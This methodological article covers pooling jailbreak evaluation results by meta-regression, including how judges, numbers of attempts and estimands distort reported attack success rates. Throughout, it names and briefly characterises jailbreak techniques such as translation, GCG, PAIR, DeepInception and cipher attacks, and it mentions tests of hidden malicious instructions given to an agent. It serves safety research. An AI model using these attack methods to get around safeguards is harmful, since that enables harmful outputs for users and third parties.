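# Pooling AI safety evaluations by meta-regression when study quality is unreported: proxy measures of quality and the bias that remains

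## What meta-regression does, and why unreported quality is a problem

Meta-analysis statistically combines the results of separate studies. Meta-regression also relates those results to features of the studies, to explain why the results differ. Medical researchers and economists have used both methods for decades. The methods could now be useful in AI safety research, especially for studying jailbreaks, which are attacks that get a language model to answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. Papers on jailbreaks report very different success rates, but they often omit the details of method that would explain the differences.

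Two hypothetical papers each test the same language model on 100 harmful requests, using attacks of the same general type. Paper A reports a success rate of 90% and Paper B a rate of 30%. Neither states its criterion for a successful attack. Chance cannot explain the gap, because the rate in a sample of 100 rarely differs from the true rate by more than ten percentage points. Paper A may have used a better attack, or it may have counted every response that lacked a refusal as a success, while Paper B counted only useful answers to the harmful request. A reader cannot tell which explanation is correct.

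The second reason can produce gaps this large. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three language models and scored the results in three ways. Attacks that translate the request into a less common language succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) when success meant that the response contained no refusal phrases, but in 4 of 150 (2.7%) when another language model graded the responses for specific and convincing content. The researchers read the 50 final responses from one of the three models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

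### Success rates and judges

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests in a test for which a judge counted the attack as a success. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety evaluation, describes ASR as the field's most widely used metric and notes that researchers have no agreed definition of success. The harmful requests usually come from a safety benchmark, a fixed collection of requests that researchers can reuse.

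The judge, which decides whether a response counts as a success, may be a person, a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier or a language model following written instructions. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges with human labels. On 330 responses with no outright refusals, about a third of those that one widely used judge passed as successes were failures according to the human labels. The best of the six wrongly passed 3.9% of the failures.

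Such errors feed straight into the reported rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the formula for the simplest case, with one attempt per request:

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is the true probability of success, TPR (the true positive rate) is the share of real successes that the judge marks as successes, and FPR (the false positive rate) is the share of failures that it marks as successes. A judge that marked every real success correctly but also passed 86% of failures would report a true rate of 30% as 90%. This error alone could explain the results of Papers A and B.

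In this formula, α is the estimand, the exact quantity a study is meant to estimate, and the ASR is an estimate of it. Stating an estimand fully means specifying the set of requests, the number of attempts allowed and the definition of success. Study quality, q, is how accurately a study's method measures its estimand. Cochrane, which publishes the standard handbook for reviews of medical trials, distinguishes bias, which would make repeated runs of a study wrong on average, from imprecision, which is random error that shrinks as a study grows. A large study can therefore be precise but still have low quality, for example if it uses a bad judge to score ten thousand requests.

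### Pooling results

Analysts usually convert success rates to log-odds before combining them. The log-odds of a rate p is ln(p/(1 − p)), so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 2.20 and 30% becomes −0.85. Log-odds are easier to model with a straight line because, unlike rates, they have no upper or lower limit.

A pooled result is a weighted average. *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026) explains that the usual weight for a study is one divided by the variance of its estimate, so larger studies count for more. Fixed-effect pooling is usually taken to assume that all the studies estimate one common value and that their results differ only by chance. For Papers A and B, it gives an average of 52%, with a 95% confidence interval from 43% to 60% that excludes both papers' results.

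Random-effects pooling assumes instead that each study has its own true value, and that these values follow a distribution, usually a bell curve. The variance of that distribution, called the between-study variance or τ², measures how much true results differ across studies beyond what sampling chance explains. For Papers A and B, a standard calculation puts τ² at about 4.6 on the log-odds scale, and the average becomes 66%, with an interval from 9% to 97%. Two studies are too few to pool in practice, but this second interval better reflects the evidence from both than the first does.

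A related statistic, I², is the percentage of the variability in results that comes from real differences between studies rather than sampling error. It is 98% here. I² is a proportion, so it does not measure the size of the differences. Very large studies can produce a high I² even when their results are close together. Neither τ² nor I² separates real differences between attacks from differences between judges, because both kinds of difference contribute to τ² in the same way.

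### The regression model

Meta-regression tries to explain part of τ². The model for a single study is

y = β0 + β1x + γq + u + e

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| y | The study's result, here the log-odds of its ASR |
| β0 | The expected result when x and q are both zero |
| x | A moderator: a recorded feature of the study, such as 1 for an automated attack and 0 for a hand-written one |
| β1 | The difference in y that goes with a one-unit difference in x, between studies of equal quality |
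| q | Study quality |
| γ | The difference in y that goes with a one-unit difference in quality, between studies with the same x |
| u | The study's own departure from the line, with variance τ² |
| e | Sampling error, which shrinks as the number of requests grows |

When the model includes moderators, τ² is the between-study variance that they leave unexplained. The manual for *meta regress*, a command in the statistics package Stata, gives a medical example with 13 trials of a tuberculosis vaccine, using each trial's distance from the equator as the moderator. Each additional degree of latitude goes with a fall of 0.029 in the logarithm of the risk ratio, meaning that the vaccine looked more protective further from the equator. Latitude accounts for roughly 76% of the between-study variance, and 68% of the variability still left over reflects real differences between trials. Latitude presumably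 stands in for something else that changes with it and affects how well the vaccine works, but the regression cannot identify what that is.

Including the term γq means assuming that weak methods push results mainly in one direction. In jailbreak research they often push results upward, because scoring by a list of refusal phrases counts any response without those phrases as a success, even nonsense. In that case γ is negative, meaning that better studies report lower success rates. There are exceptions. Nguyen and colleagues also used a trained classifier, which recorded no successes for an attack based on fictional scenarios, while the language-model judge put the same attack's success rate at 37.3%. Where weak methods err upward as often as downward, γ is close to zero and poor quality shows up as extra scatter in u.

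### What happens when quality is missing

An analyst can fit the full model only if q is on record for every study. Often it is not: Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers frequently define ASR ambiguously and leave its computation out of the accompanying code. The simplest response is to drop q and regress y on x alone. To see what this does, split quality into a part that follows x and a part that does not:

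q = δ0 + δx + r

The number δ is the slope of q on x. When x marks two kinds of study, δ is just the difference in average quality between them. The remainder, r, is unrelated to x. Substituting this into the model gives

y = (β0 + γδ0) + (β1 + γδ)x + (γr + u + e)

The regression without q therefore estimates β1 + γδ instead of β1. The difference, γδ, is the omitted-variable bias. It is zero if quality does not affect results (γ = 0) or does not vary with the moderator (δ = 0). Adding more studies narrows the confidence interval around β1 + γδ but does not reduce the bias.

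The same arithmetic applies to house prices. Suppose each square metre of floor adds £3,000 to the price of a house, and houses with swimming pools are on average 40 square metres larger than houses without. Someone who compares the two groups' prices without accounting for floor area will overstate the value of a pool by £3,000 × 40, or £120,000.

The following figures for jailbreaks are invented. Let q be 1 for a study with a sound method and 0 for any other, and suppose that a sound method lowers the log-odds of success by 1.5, so that γ = −1.5. Suppose also that 30% of the studies of automated attacks are sound, against 70% of the studies of hand-written ones. Then δ = 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, and the bias is −1.5 × −0.4 = 0.6. If automated attacks truly raise the log-odds by 0.5, the regression without q will estimate an increase of 1.1. This corresponds to an odds ratio of about 3, when the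 true ratio is about 1.65.

The part of quality that x does not predict enters the error term as γr. This inflates the estimate of τ², so an analyst may conclude that attacks vary more in effectiveness than they do.

The same problems arise outside AI. Deeks and colleagues stress that meta-regression is observational even when every study in it is a randomised trial, because nobody assigned the trials' features at random. Their example is bone marrow transplants between siblings. An analysis might link success to the donor's age, but siblings tend to be close in age, and the patient's age is the more likely cause. Columbia Public Health's methods guide, *Meta-Regression*, lists among the method's assumptions that no predictors have been omitted, and warns that poor reporting of study features can make proper adjustment impossible.

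### Proxies, and three meanings of "a good paper"

A proxy is a recorded feature that an analyst uses in place of unrecorded quality. Possible proxies for the quality of jailbreak papers include venue, number of citations and availability of code. In economics, IZA World of Labor's *Meta-regression analysis* lists citation counts and journal impact factors (roughly, the average citations per article) among the common weights for pooling estimates, alongside sample size and precision. An analyst can also use a proxy as a predictor in the regression in place of q. This removes only part of the bias γδ, and more bias remains the more loosely the proxy tracks quality.

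How loosely a proxy tracks study quality depends partly on what it records, because people use "a good paper" to mean at least three things: that the study measured its estimand accurately, that the authors described their method fully, or that the paper is prestigious.

Even careful definitions can blur the first two. In *The Cochrane Collaboration's tool for assessing risk of bias in randomised trials*, Higgins, Altman and colleagues write that study quality "is not well defined", and relate it to how well a trial's design, conduct, analysis and presentation suit its question. The definition of q used here leaves out presentation, which belongs to reporting, because describing a study more clearly does not change the number it produced.

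*Cars, CONSORT 2010, and Clinical Practice*, a commentary on a reporting guideline for medical trials, describes the four combinations of good or flawed studies with clear or poor reports. A flawed study with a clear report does limited damage because readers can see the flaw. When a study is poorly reported, readers cannot tell whether it is excellent or worthless. Jailbreak papers can fall into any of the four groups. Authors who publish their full list of refusal phrases have reported their judge fully, but the judge may still be inaccurate. A company that has experts check every response but publishes only a single percentage has measured carefully and reported poorly. Available code is therefore mainly a sign of full reporting, and it indicates accurate measurement only to the extent that careful authors are also the ones who share code.

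Prestige is an even less direct measure of a study's quality. Dougherty and Horne (2022), in *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators*, examined more than 45,000 articles, mainly from psychology and neuroscience, and 190 replication attempts. Citations and impact factors predicted research quality weakly and inconsistently, and sometimes in the wrong direction. Those fields publish differently from machine learning, so the finding doesn't settle whether the same is true of jailbreak papers, but it puts the burden of proof on anyone who treats venue as a measure of accuracy.

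### Two aims of pooling

People pool safety results either to estimate an average level, such as how often attacks succeed against a certain kind of model, or to estimate a difference between kinds of study, such as whether automated attacks succeed more often than hand-written ones. Unreported study quality affects these two estimates differently.

The error in the average level is γ multiplied by the gap between the studies' average quality and the quality of a sound study, and it does not depend on the moderator. In the invented figures above, if each type of attack has the same number of studies, half of all the studies are sound. The pooled log-odds is therefore too high by 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and a true rate of 30% appears as 48%. Random-effects pooling does not correct this error. Deeks and colleagues point out that its average is correct only if the studies' biases fall symmetrically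 on either side of the truth, which they consider unlikely.

The error in the estimated difference is γδ, so study quality biases the difference only when it is unequal between the two types of attack. If 30% of the studies of each type were sound, the estimate of the average level would be worse than before, with a true 30% appearing as 55%, but the estimated difference would be unbiased.

That last result is exact for the model, which treats poor quality as a shift of fixed size on the log-odds scale. Real judges' errors do not fit this assumption as well. Suppose that two attacks truly succeed 60% and 40% of the time, and that one judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% scores both. The expected rates are 66% and 54%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 12. Equal measurement quality therefore prevents a false difference from appearing, but it does not guarantee that a true difference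 will have the right size.

The opposite case, a sound average with a false difference, is also possible. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two AI systems both have a true success rate of 50%, and a judge scores 80% of each system's responses correctly. Its mistakes mostly raise one system's rate and lower the other's, so the expected measured rates are 60% and 46%. The average, 53%, is nearly correct, but the 14-point difference comes entirely from the judge's mistakes.

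To correct a difference between kinds of study, the analyst needs a proxy that tracks how quality varies between them. Correcting an average level also requires knowing which value of the proxy corresponds to a sound study. For example, a regression that includes venue can predict the success rate that a paper at a leading conference would report, but this is the true rate only if papers at leading conferences measure it accurately.

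## Deciding which results measure the same thing

A regression can adjust for study quality only among studies that set out to measure the same quantity, or estimand. If the estimands differ, the results will differ even when every study is accurate. Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together make attack success rates comparable. Conceptual coherence requires that comparing the estimands would support the conclusion the analyst wants to draw. Measurement validity requires that each rate accurately measures its estimand.

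They explain the first condition with a medical trial. If researchers compared two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the standard one, a higher figure for the new treatment would not show that it works better. A larger trial or more careful records would not help, because the two figures measure survival over different periods.

In their framework, a study's judge approximates the definition of success, and its test set is a sample from a population of harmful requests. Judge errors or an unrepresentative test set make the measurement inaccurate, but studies measure different things if they differ in the definition, the population or the attack conditions, such as the number of attempts or what the attacker can see.

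When results have different estimands, an analyst can recode them to a common estimand, analyse them in separate groups, or exclude some of them. When results share an estimand and differ only in accuracy, the difference is one of quality, and a regression might adjust for it. Treating a difference in estimand as a difference in quality distorts the adjustment. Suppose leading conferences publish more studies that allow many attempts per request. If a regression pools these with single-attempt studies, the coefficient on venue will reflect the number of attempts as well as any difference in accuracy.

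### The number of attempts

An ASR counts requests, not attempts, and many papers count a request as a success if any one of several attempts works. Let p be, for the moment, the chance that a single attempt at a given request succeeds. If attempts are independent, all K of them fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^K

An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt (p = 1%) has a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts and a 98% chance in 392, although the attack itself is no better. The number of attempts alone could explain the gap between the hypothetical Papers A and B, which reported 90% and 30%. An attack that succeeds 30% of the time on every request will succeed at least once in seven attempts on 92% of requests.

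Chouldechova and colleagues found this flaw in a published comparison. Huang and colleagues had tested two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat and reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own method, Generation Exploitation, and 0.31 for an established one, GCG. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly the model chooses its words. For each request, the researchers drew eight responses under each of 49 settings and used a scoring model to pick the most promising of the 392 for the judge. GCG adds a string of characters to the request and improves the string over 500 steps. The researchers drew only one GCG response per request, using the final string. A more even comparison would have counted GCG as successful whenever any of 392 intermediate strings worked.

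To see how much of the 0.89 came from repeated attempts, Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment with 49 responses per request at every setting. On the 13B model, the success rate for a single response stayed near 0.2 at almost all settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose as the settings became more random. Greater randomness had given many requests a small chance of success where they previously had almost none, and a 5% chance per response becomes a 92% chance of at least one success in 49.

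Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar problem with the baselines that papers use. *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu et al., 2024) compared 17 attacks on eight models, counting a request as a success if any of roughly 50 attempts worked. Its baseline was a single response to each unmodified request, which succeeded at a rate of 0.31 on Llama 2 7B Chat. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 unmodified requests to that model 50 times each, with its responses set to be very random, and reached a success rate of 0.83. The best of the 17 attacks had scored 0.88 on this model, and most of the others below 0.6. The two teams used different judges, so 0.83 and 0.88 are not strictly comparable, but most of the attacks had no clear advantage over repeating the unmodified request.

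The formula can convert every result to a single attempt only if all requests are equally hard. Suppose two attacks each have a one-attempt ASR of 20%. One succeeds 20% of the time on every request, and the other succeeds 40% of the time on half the requests and never on the rest. After 50 attempts, the first attack will have succeeded on practically every request, and the second on only half. Converting between numbers of attempts therefore requires results for individual requests, which papers rarely report. The formula also fails for attacks that use each refusal to revise the next attempt, because their attempts are not independent.

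Recoding is straightforward when papers report success rates after different numbers of attempts. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) does this for 11 attacks, each allowed up to 100 calls to the target model per request. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP, which uses a second model to search for better wordings, led Best-of-N, which makes random changes to the text, by 60.5% to 43.5% after five calls. After 100 calls, Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5%. A meta-regression comparing these two types of attack could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on how many calls its studies allowed.

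Attacks that make the same number of calls to the target can also differ in the other resources they use. In the same experiment, ReNeLLM had the highest average success rate and needed only 3.9 calls to the target per request on average, but it first made many calls to another model that rewrote the request. Analysts have to decide which resource matters for their question. Someone estimating the risk to a company that suspends abusive accounts would match studies on calls to the target, whereas someone estimating an attacker's expenses would count calls to every model involved.

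Results produced with the same software may not come from matched attempts. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) describes a system that turns published attacks into runnable code. Its main benchmark keeps each paper's own settings to reproduce the original method faithfully. The developers warn against using ASR alone to compare attacks with very different budgets, and they also report the average number of tokens (the units of text a model processes).

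### Attack settings, requests and definitions of success

Most attacks have adjustable settings, and authors can summarise the results across them in several ways. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested an attack called bijection learning, which teaches the model a cipher through examples and then sends the harmful request in that cipher. They tried 36 combinations of settings on Mistral 7B, with 100 requests. The average combination succeeded on 15.9% of requests and the best on 81%, and every request succeeded under at least one combination. All three figures accurately summarise the same data, but they have different estimands.

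| Quantity that papers call ASR | When a request counts as a success | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One response | The only response succeeds | 0.31 for GCG |
| Best of K responses | At least one of K responses succeeds | 0.89 for Generation Exploitation, with K = 392 |
| Average setting | The attack succeeds under a given setting, averaged over all settings | 15.9% for bijection learning |
| Best single setting | The attack succeeds under whichever setting has the highest overall rate | 81% for bijection learning |
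| Any setting | The attack succeeds under at least one setting | 100% for bijection learning |

Authors don't name these quantities consistently. Chouldechova and colleagues found that Chu and colleagues used "Top-1" for a rate that allows a different attack prompt for each request, while the GPTFuzzer paper used it for the rate of the single best attack template. Whoever codes the studies has to work from the description of the procedure. They should also note whether the authors chose the best setting on the same requests they used to report its success. The best of 36 settings on one set of 100 requests will usually do worse on new requests, because part of its lead was luck.

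The choice of requests can fall under either condition. Chouldechova and colleagues read the 160 requests in Chu and colleagues' study, which were meant to violate AI companies' usage policies, and found that some plainly did not, such as a question about using adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly violate the policy for one of the ten requests about political activities, might violate it for seven and would not for two. They treat such mismatches as a failure of measurement, because the requests did not represent the population they were supposed to represent. They treat comparisons between categories of harm as a failure of coherence, because nobody has calibrated the categories to be equally difficult.

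When papers use different benchmarks, a meta-analyst has to decide whether their results measure the same thing. If the goal is to estimate success on harmful requests in general, each benchmark is a more or less representative sample of those requests, and the choice of benchmark is part of a study's quality. If the goal is to estimate success on one particular benchmark, results from other benchmarks measure something different and belong in another group.

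Definitions of success need the same attention. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) tested whether an AI agent would follow malicious instructions hidden in outside content, and had two judges score the same 14,560 runs. The judges reported similar rates of full success (5.6% and 5.3%) but different rates of partial success (2.0% and 7.3%), so their combined rates were 7.6% and 12.6%. Whether the two results look similar therefore depends on whether an analyst extracts only full successes or includes partial ones. Even the similar rates of full success don't show that the judges agreed on individual runs, since they could have counted different runs as successes.

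The analyst needs to choose a definition of the outcome before sorting the studies. Keyword matching, which scores responses against a list of refusal phrases, may be a reasonable measure of whether a model refuses, but it is a poor measure of whether the model gives useful help. Researchers who use it and say they are measuring refusals have a different estimand from a study of useful help, while those who say they are measuring useful help have the same estimand but a poor judge. Many papers do not specify either. The practical solution is to fix one definition for the meta-analysis, such as specific and usable help with the request, and treat every judge as a more or less accurate measure of it. The choice of judge then becomes a matter of study quality, but only for papers that could plausibly have had the same aim.

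### How a judge's errors depend on the true rate

The earlier formula for judge error adds the real successes that a judge passes to the failures that it passes. Rearranging it shows how the reported rate depends on the true one:

E(ASR) = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α) = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α

The expected ASR is therefore a straight line that runs from FPR, when no attack truly succeeds, to TPR, when all of them do. For a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2, it is 0.2 + 0.7α:

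| True rate | Expected reported rate | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.235 | +1.76 |
| 0.50 | 0.55 | +0.20 |
| 0.90 | 0.83 | −0.61 |

This judge overstates any true rate below two-thirds and understates any above it, so a single γ in the meta-regression model can at best describe the average shift for the true rates in the data.

Differences between attacks shrink on this scale too. True rates of 5% and 50% are 2.94 apart in log-odds, but the rates this judge reports are only 1.38 apart. Analysts can limit the problem by grouping studies whose true rates are probably similar. They can also add a term that lets the effect of quality vary with the type of attack, but this term requires more studies. If they have measured a judge's TPR and FPR, they can instead solve the equation for α.

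Using the same judge in every study does not guarantee equal quality, as the earlier example of two equally vulnerable AI systems showed. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a real case in which Andriushchenko and colleagues scored one attack on two of Anthropic's models. According to a judge that followed simple rules, the attack succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A language-model judge reversed the order, with 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet. At least one of the judges must have treated the two models' responses differently. The judge's instructions also matter. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences, reports that measured success changed when researchers rejudged identical responses with a different description of the harmful behaviour.

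Repeated attempts make a false positive on a request more likely. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a judge that marks 1% of failed responses as successes. If its errors are independent and each request gets 50 attempts, the judge will record at least one success on 39.5% of requests even if every response is a failure. A judge that is accurate on single responses may therefore be unsuitable for a study that counts a request as a success if any attempt succeeds.

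Their own data suggest that this happens in practice. They sent each of 50 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times and counted a request as a success if any response passed. The success rate was 100% with keyword matching, 80% with a trained classifier and 50% with a language-model judge. One researcher who read the responses informally estimated it at about 42%. Some passing responses were incoherent text containing words from the request.

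### Eight attacks under three judges

The main experiment by Nguyen and colleagues (October 2026), the source of the earlier translation example, shows most clearly how much a judge can affect results when the attacks, models and requests stay the same. It tested three small, open models (Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B) on 50 requests from AdvBench, a widely used benchmark. The judges were a list of refusal phrases, a classifier trained on human preferences between responses, and the language model Qwen3-30B, given published instructions for rating how specific and convincing a response is.

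The table combines results for the three models, so each rate is out of 150 cases. The last column, calculated from the published counts, is the log-odds of the keyword result minus the log-odds of the language-model result.

| Attack | Keyword list | Classifier | Language model | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% | 6.8 |
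| PAIR (a second model revises the request) | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% | 3.7 |
| Rewriting by the target model | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% | 3.2 |
| GCG (an optimised string of characters) | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% | 1.7 |
| DeepInception (nested fictional scenarios) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% | 1.2 |
| AutoDAN (an evolutionary search for wordings) | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% | 1.1 |
| Persuasion techniques | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% | 0.4 |
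| Examples of harmful answers before the request | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% | −0.1 |
| Average | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% | 2.2 |

Subtracting the average difference of 2.2 from the log-odds of every study that used keyword matching would not reliably correct the results. For translation attacks, this would turn 96.0% into 72%, but the language-model judge recorded 2.7%. For persuasion, it would turn 62.0% into 15%, but the language-model judge recorded 52.7%. The corrected results would still rank translation far above persuasion, the reverse of the language-model judge's ranking.

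A single pair of error rates could not explain the pattern either, because the attack with the highest keyword result has the lowest language-model result. If the language-model judge were always right and keyword matching had the same TPR and FPR for every attack, the keyword results would rise linearly with the true rate, as long as keyword matching was better than chance. The error rates must therefore differ between attacks, so in a meta-regression the effect of quality would depend on the moderator.

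The experiment is an imperfect measure of judge error. Nobody has checked the language-model judge against human labels in this setting, and the same model helped to generate some of the attacks. When an attack produced several responses, the procedures selected among them differently, so the differences in their results reflect selection as well as judging. Keyword matching counted a success if any response passed, the classifier scored the response that a separate model had chosen, and the language-model judge took the highest of its scores. The researchers ran the full experiment once and do not claim statistical significance.

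The attacks also had unequal numbers of attempts, so no column ranks them fairly. When the researchers allowed each of two attacks on Vicuna at most five responses, rewriting's score fell from 64% to 16% and DeepInception's rose from 32% to 66%. For rewriting, this change also reduced the number of separate searches from five to one, so the number of responses alone does not explain the drop.

These results are evidence about the effect of judging, not about how safe current models are. The three models are small and far behind today's leading systems, and the 50 requests cover only a narrow range of harms.

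### Whether to pool at all

Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, reviewed 373 studies of language-model evaluation and safety and chose a narrative summary over a meta-analysis. They argue that the studies' benchmarks, judges and assumptions about attackers vary too much for a pooled estimate to be meaningful. They avoided comparing numbers across papers when differences in procedure changed the estimand. They also did not treat a high success rate as strong evidence when the judge or the number of attempts was unclear, or citation counts as a sign of quality.

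Chouldechova and colleagues also note that researchers often cannot correct either kind of problem afterwards unless the original team kept very detailed records. In their own case study, reanalysing existing records was not enough, and they had to run new experiments.

The objection is convincing against a single average for the whole field. An average of one-response rates and best-of-392 rates does not estimate the success of any attack under any conditions, and adjusting for study quality cannot fix this. Random-effects pooling does not help either, because it describes how much the true values vary but does not make them values of the same quantity.

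People may still compare results that analysts decline to pool. *Jailbreaking LLMs*, a survey of research from 2022 to 2025, reports that advanced automated attacks succeed 90–99% of the time on models with public weights, while attacks without inside access succeed 80–94% of the time on proprietary models. These ranges do not account for differences in attempts, judges or requests, but a reader could easily conclude from them that proprietary models are slightly safer. In a formal analysis, researchers must at least list such differences and decide what to do about them.

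The usual compromise is to pool only within narrow groups of matched studies, as medical reviews of language models already do. *Comparing Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Professionals and Large Language Models* covers studies that differed in medical specialty, method and outcome measure, so it pools only the 18 that reported accuracy on the primary diagnosis. Even in that group, I² was 77%. *Do Multimodal Vision-Language Models Enhance the Medical Diagnostic Process?* reports no pooled estimate because its 18 studies were too dissimilar for the planned meta-analysis.

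Results that share an outcome name may not measure the same thing. *Large language model integrations in cancer decision-making* pooled 19 of 56 studies that each had at least two experienced clinicians as graders and either 20 questions or 10 cases. Pooled accuracy was 76.2% (I² = 67.2%). One of the 19 studies used a four-point accuracy scale, while another used a score from 0 to 1 that combined completeness, correctness and comprehensiveness. The same problem would arise in pooling jailbreak papers that all report "ASR" on the same benchmark but define success differently.

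Software may help to form the groups. *Learning study similarity to investigate heterogeneity in meta-analysis using LLMs* (2026) proposes using a language model to represent each study's characteristics, clustering similar studies, and running a separate meta-analysis in each cluster. The approach can only use characteristics that the papers describe, so two studies with very different but unreported judges could still end up together. Whatever the method, analysts should form the groups without looking at the success rates, because grouping studies by their results would make each group look consistent even if its members measured different things.

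Searches of arXiv, PubMed and the wider web in December 2026 found no meta-regression of jailbreak success rates across papers. Researchers have used the method on other results from language models. *A meta-analysis on the performance of machine-learning based language models* (2025) combined 20 studies of sentiment analysis, the task of classifying text as positive or negative. It found an average accuracy of 80%, attributed about 71% of the variation to differences between studies, and tried to explain those differences by meta-regression. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) applied meta-regression to the automated grading of short answers, with separate terms for the question, study, model and type of training. The closest example to safety research is *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), which repeated its analysis with only peer-reviewed studies and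 reached the same conclusion.

Results on sentiment analysis and grading are easier to pool than results on jailbreaks because those studies usually compare a model's answers with labels or marks that people have already assigned. Jailbreak studies have no such labels, so each team has to decide what counts as a success and how to detect it.

A matched group of jailbreak papers might use the same benchmark and target model, allow one response per request, and aim to measure useful help with the request. Their judges would still differ, which is the kind of difference a quality adjustment is meant to address. Each added criterion makes the studies in the group more alike but leaves fewer of them to estimate the effect of a moderator. Comparisons between attacks within one paper often meet several criteria automatically. Across papers, analysts can match studies only on the features that authors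 report.

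## Recording what papers report and handling what they omit

Before fitting a regression, an analyst has to turn each paper into a row of data. A coding sheet lists the details to look for and the rules for recording them, including what to enter when a paper omits a detail.

### A coding sheet for safety evaluations

The sheet below covers details that can change an ASR or the weight it should receive. Many entries follow reporting recommendations from Nguyen and colleagues.

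| Item | What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Type, model version, instructions and passing score | The choice of judge can reverse a ranking of attacks |
| Judge's accuracy | True and false positive rates against human labels, and which responses the authors used to measure them | With both rates, an analyst can estimate the true success rate from the reported one |
| Attempts | Responses per request, separate searches, attack settings tried, and the rule for combining them | They are part of the estimand |
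| Stopping rule | The maximum number of attempts, and what ends a search early | A search that stops at the first apparent success may have stopped at a judge's mistake |
| Decoding settings | Temperature (how randomly the model chooses its words) and maximum response length | Randomness helps attacks that make many attempts, and a low length limit can cut off harmful content |
| Request set | Benchmark, version, and any requests left out | Some requests are harder than others, and some are not harmful |
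| Model version | Exact name, date, and the provider or software that ran the model | A company can change a model's safeguards without changing its name |
| Sample size | Number of requests, and how many ended in errors | It determines the study's weight |

The judge's accuracy needs its own row because a judge may be more accurate on some responses than on others. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) describes two audits that compared one judge with human labels. On requests from the same source, the judge's accuracy was 84.0% in the first audit and 78.2% in the second, where most of its errors were false positives. The second audit used only 356 responses across two sources, so chance may explain part of the gap. Even so, an accuracy figure from another paper is only a rough guide to how a judge performed in the paper being coded.

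The entry for attempts should include the attack's settings and how the paper summarised the results across them. Maple and colleagues found that, across two types of attack and three models, the success rate was 18 to 33 percentage points higher when success under any setting counted than when only the best single setting was used.

Many attacks use a judge to guide the search and a judge to score the final result. Nguyen and colleagues recommend recording the two judges separately. If the same judge does both, the search will often end on a response that the judge wrongly marked as a success, and the final score will contain the same mistake.

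The sample size to record is the number of requests. The sampling variance of a rate's log-odds is roughly 1/(np(1 − p)), where n is the number of requests and p is the success rate, so a 90% rate on 100 requests has a variance of about 0.11. A paper that draws 50 responses to each of those requests has 5,000 responses, but they are not independent, and treating them as if they were would make the variance 50 times too small.

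Each entry also needs one of three codes. "Reported" means the paper or its appendix states the detail. "Recoverable" means the coder found it in the released code or got it from the authors. "Unknown" means the coder could not get it from any of these sources. Coders should keep these codes even after filling a gap, because the analyst may later want to test whether incomplete reporting is a sign of low quality. They should also not enter a default value when a paper gives none, because released code may have changed since the experiment and the authors may have overridden its defaults.

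### How much goes unreported

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) audited about 102,000 published results from AI evaluations of all kinds in *Evaluation Cards*, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks as of June 2026. They checked whether each combination of model, benchmark and metric came with the minimum information needed to rerun the test. For most benchmarks, that was only two settings, temperature and maximum response length. Of the combinations, 96.5% lacked at least one required field.

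Model developers' own results had the largest gaps. Both the developer and an outside party had reported results for 180 model-benchmark pairs. The outside parties' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' contained none.

The 96.5% figure describes a database, and the underlying papers may report more. Many of the results came from leaderboards, so a setting that appears in a paper but not on the leaderboard counts as missing. An analyst could recover some of these details from the papers. However, the minimum does not include the judge or the number of attempts, so a jailbreak result could meet it and still be impossible to interpret.

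The audit also scored the documentation of each benchmark against a list of 28 fields, such as its goals, scoring rules and known limitations. The median score was 10.7%, or three fields. Reuel and colleagues filled many of the fields from automatically generated descriptions, which existed for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks used to test GPT-5, those with such a description scored 93% and the rest 11%. The low median therefore mostly reflects missing descriptions in the database, and is weaker evidence of what the benchmarks' creators wrote.

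For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so there was no second measurement to check it against. The audit found 181 cases in which several organisations had scored the same model on the same metric, and in 94 of them (51.9%) the scores differed by more than 5% of the metric's range. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, one organisation reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 and another reported 61.8%.

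Not all of these disagreements reflect differences in method. The 5% threshold does not account for sampling error. Two tests of 100 requests each, on a model with a true rate of 50%, would differ by more than five points over 40% of the time. Some comparisons may also involve different tests with similar names, because the software matched benchmark names correctly in only 77.4% of a checked sample.

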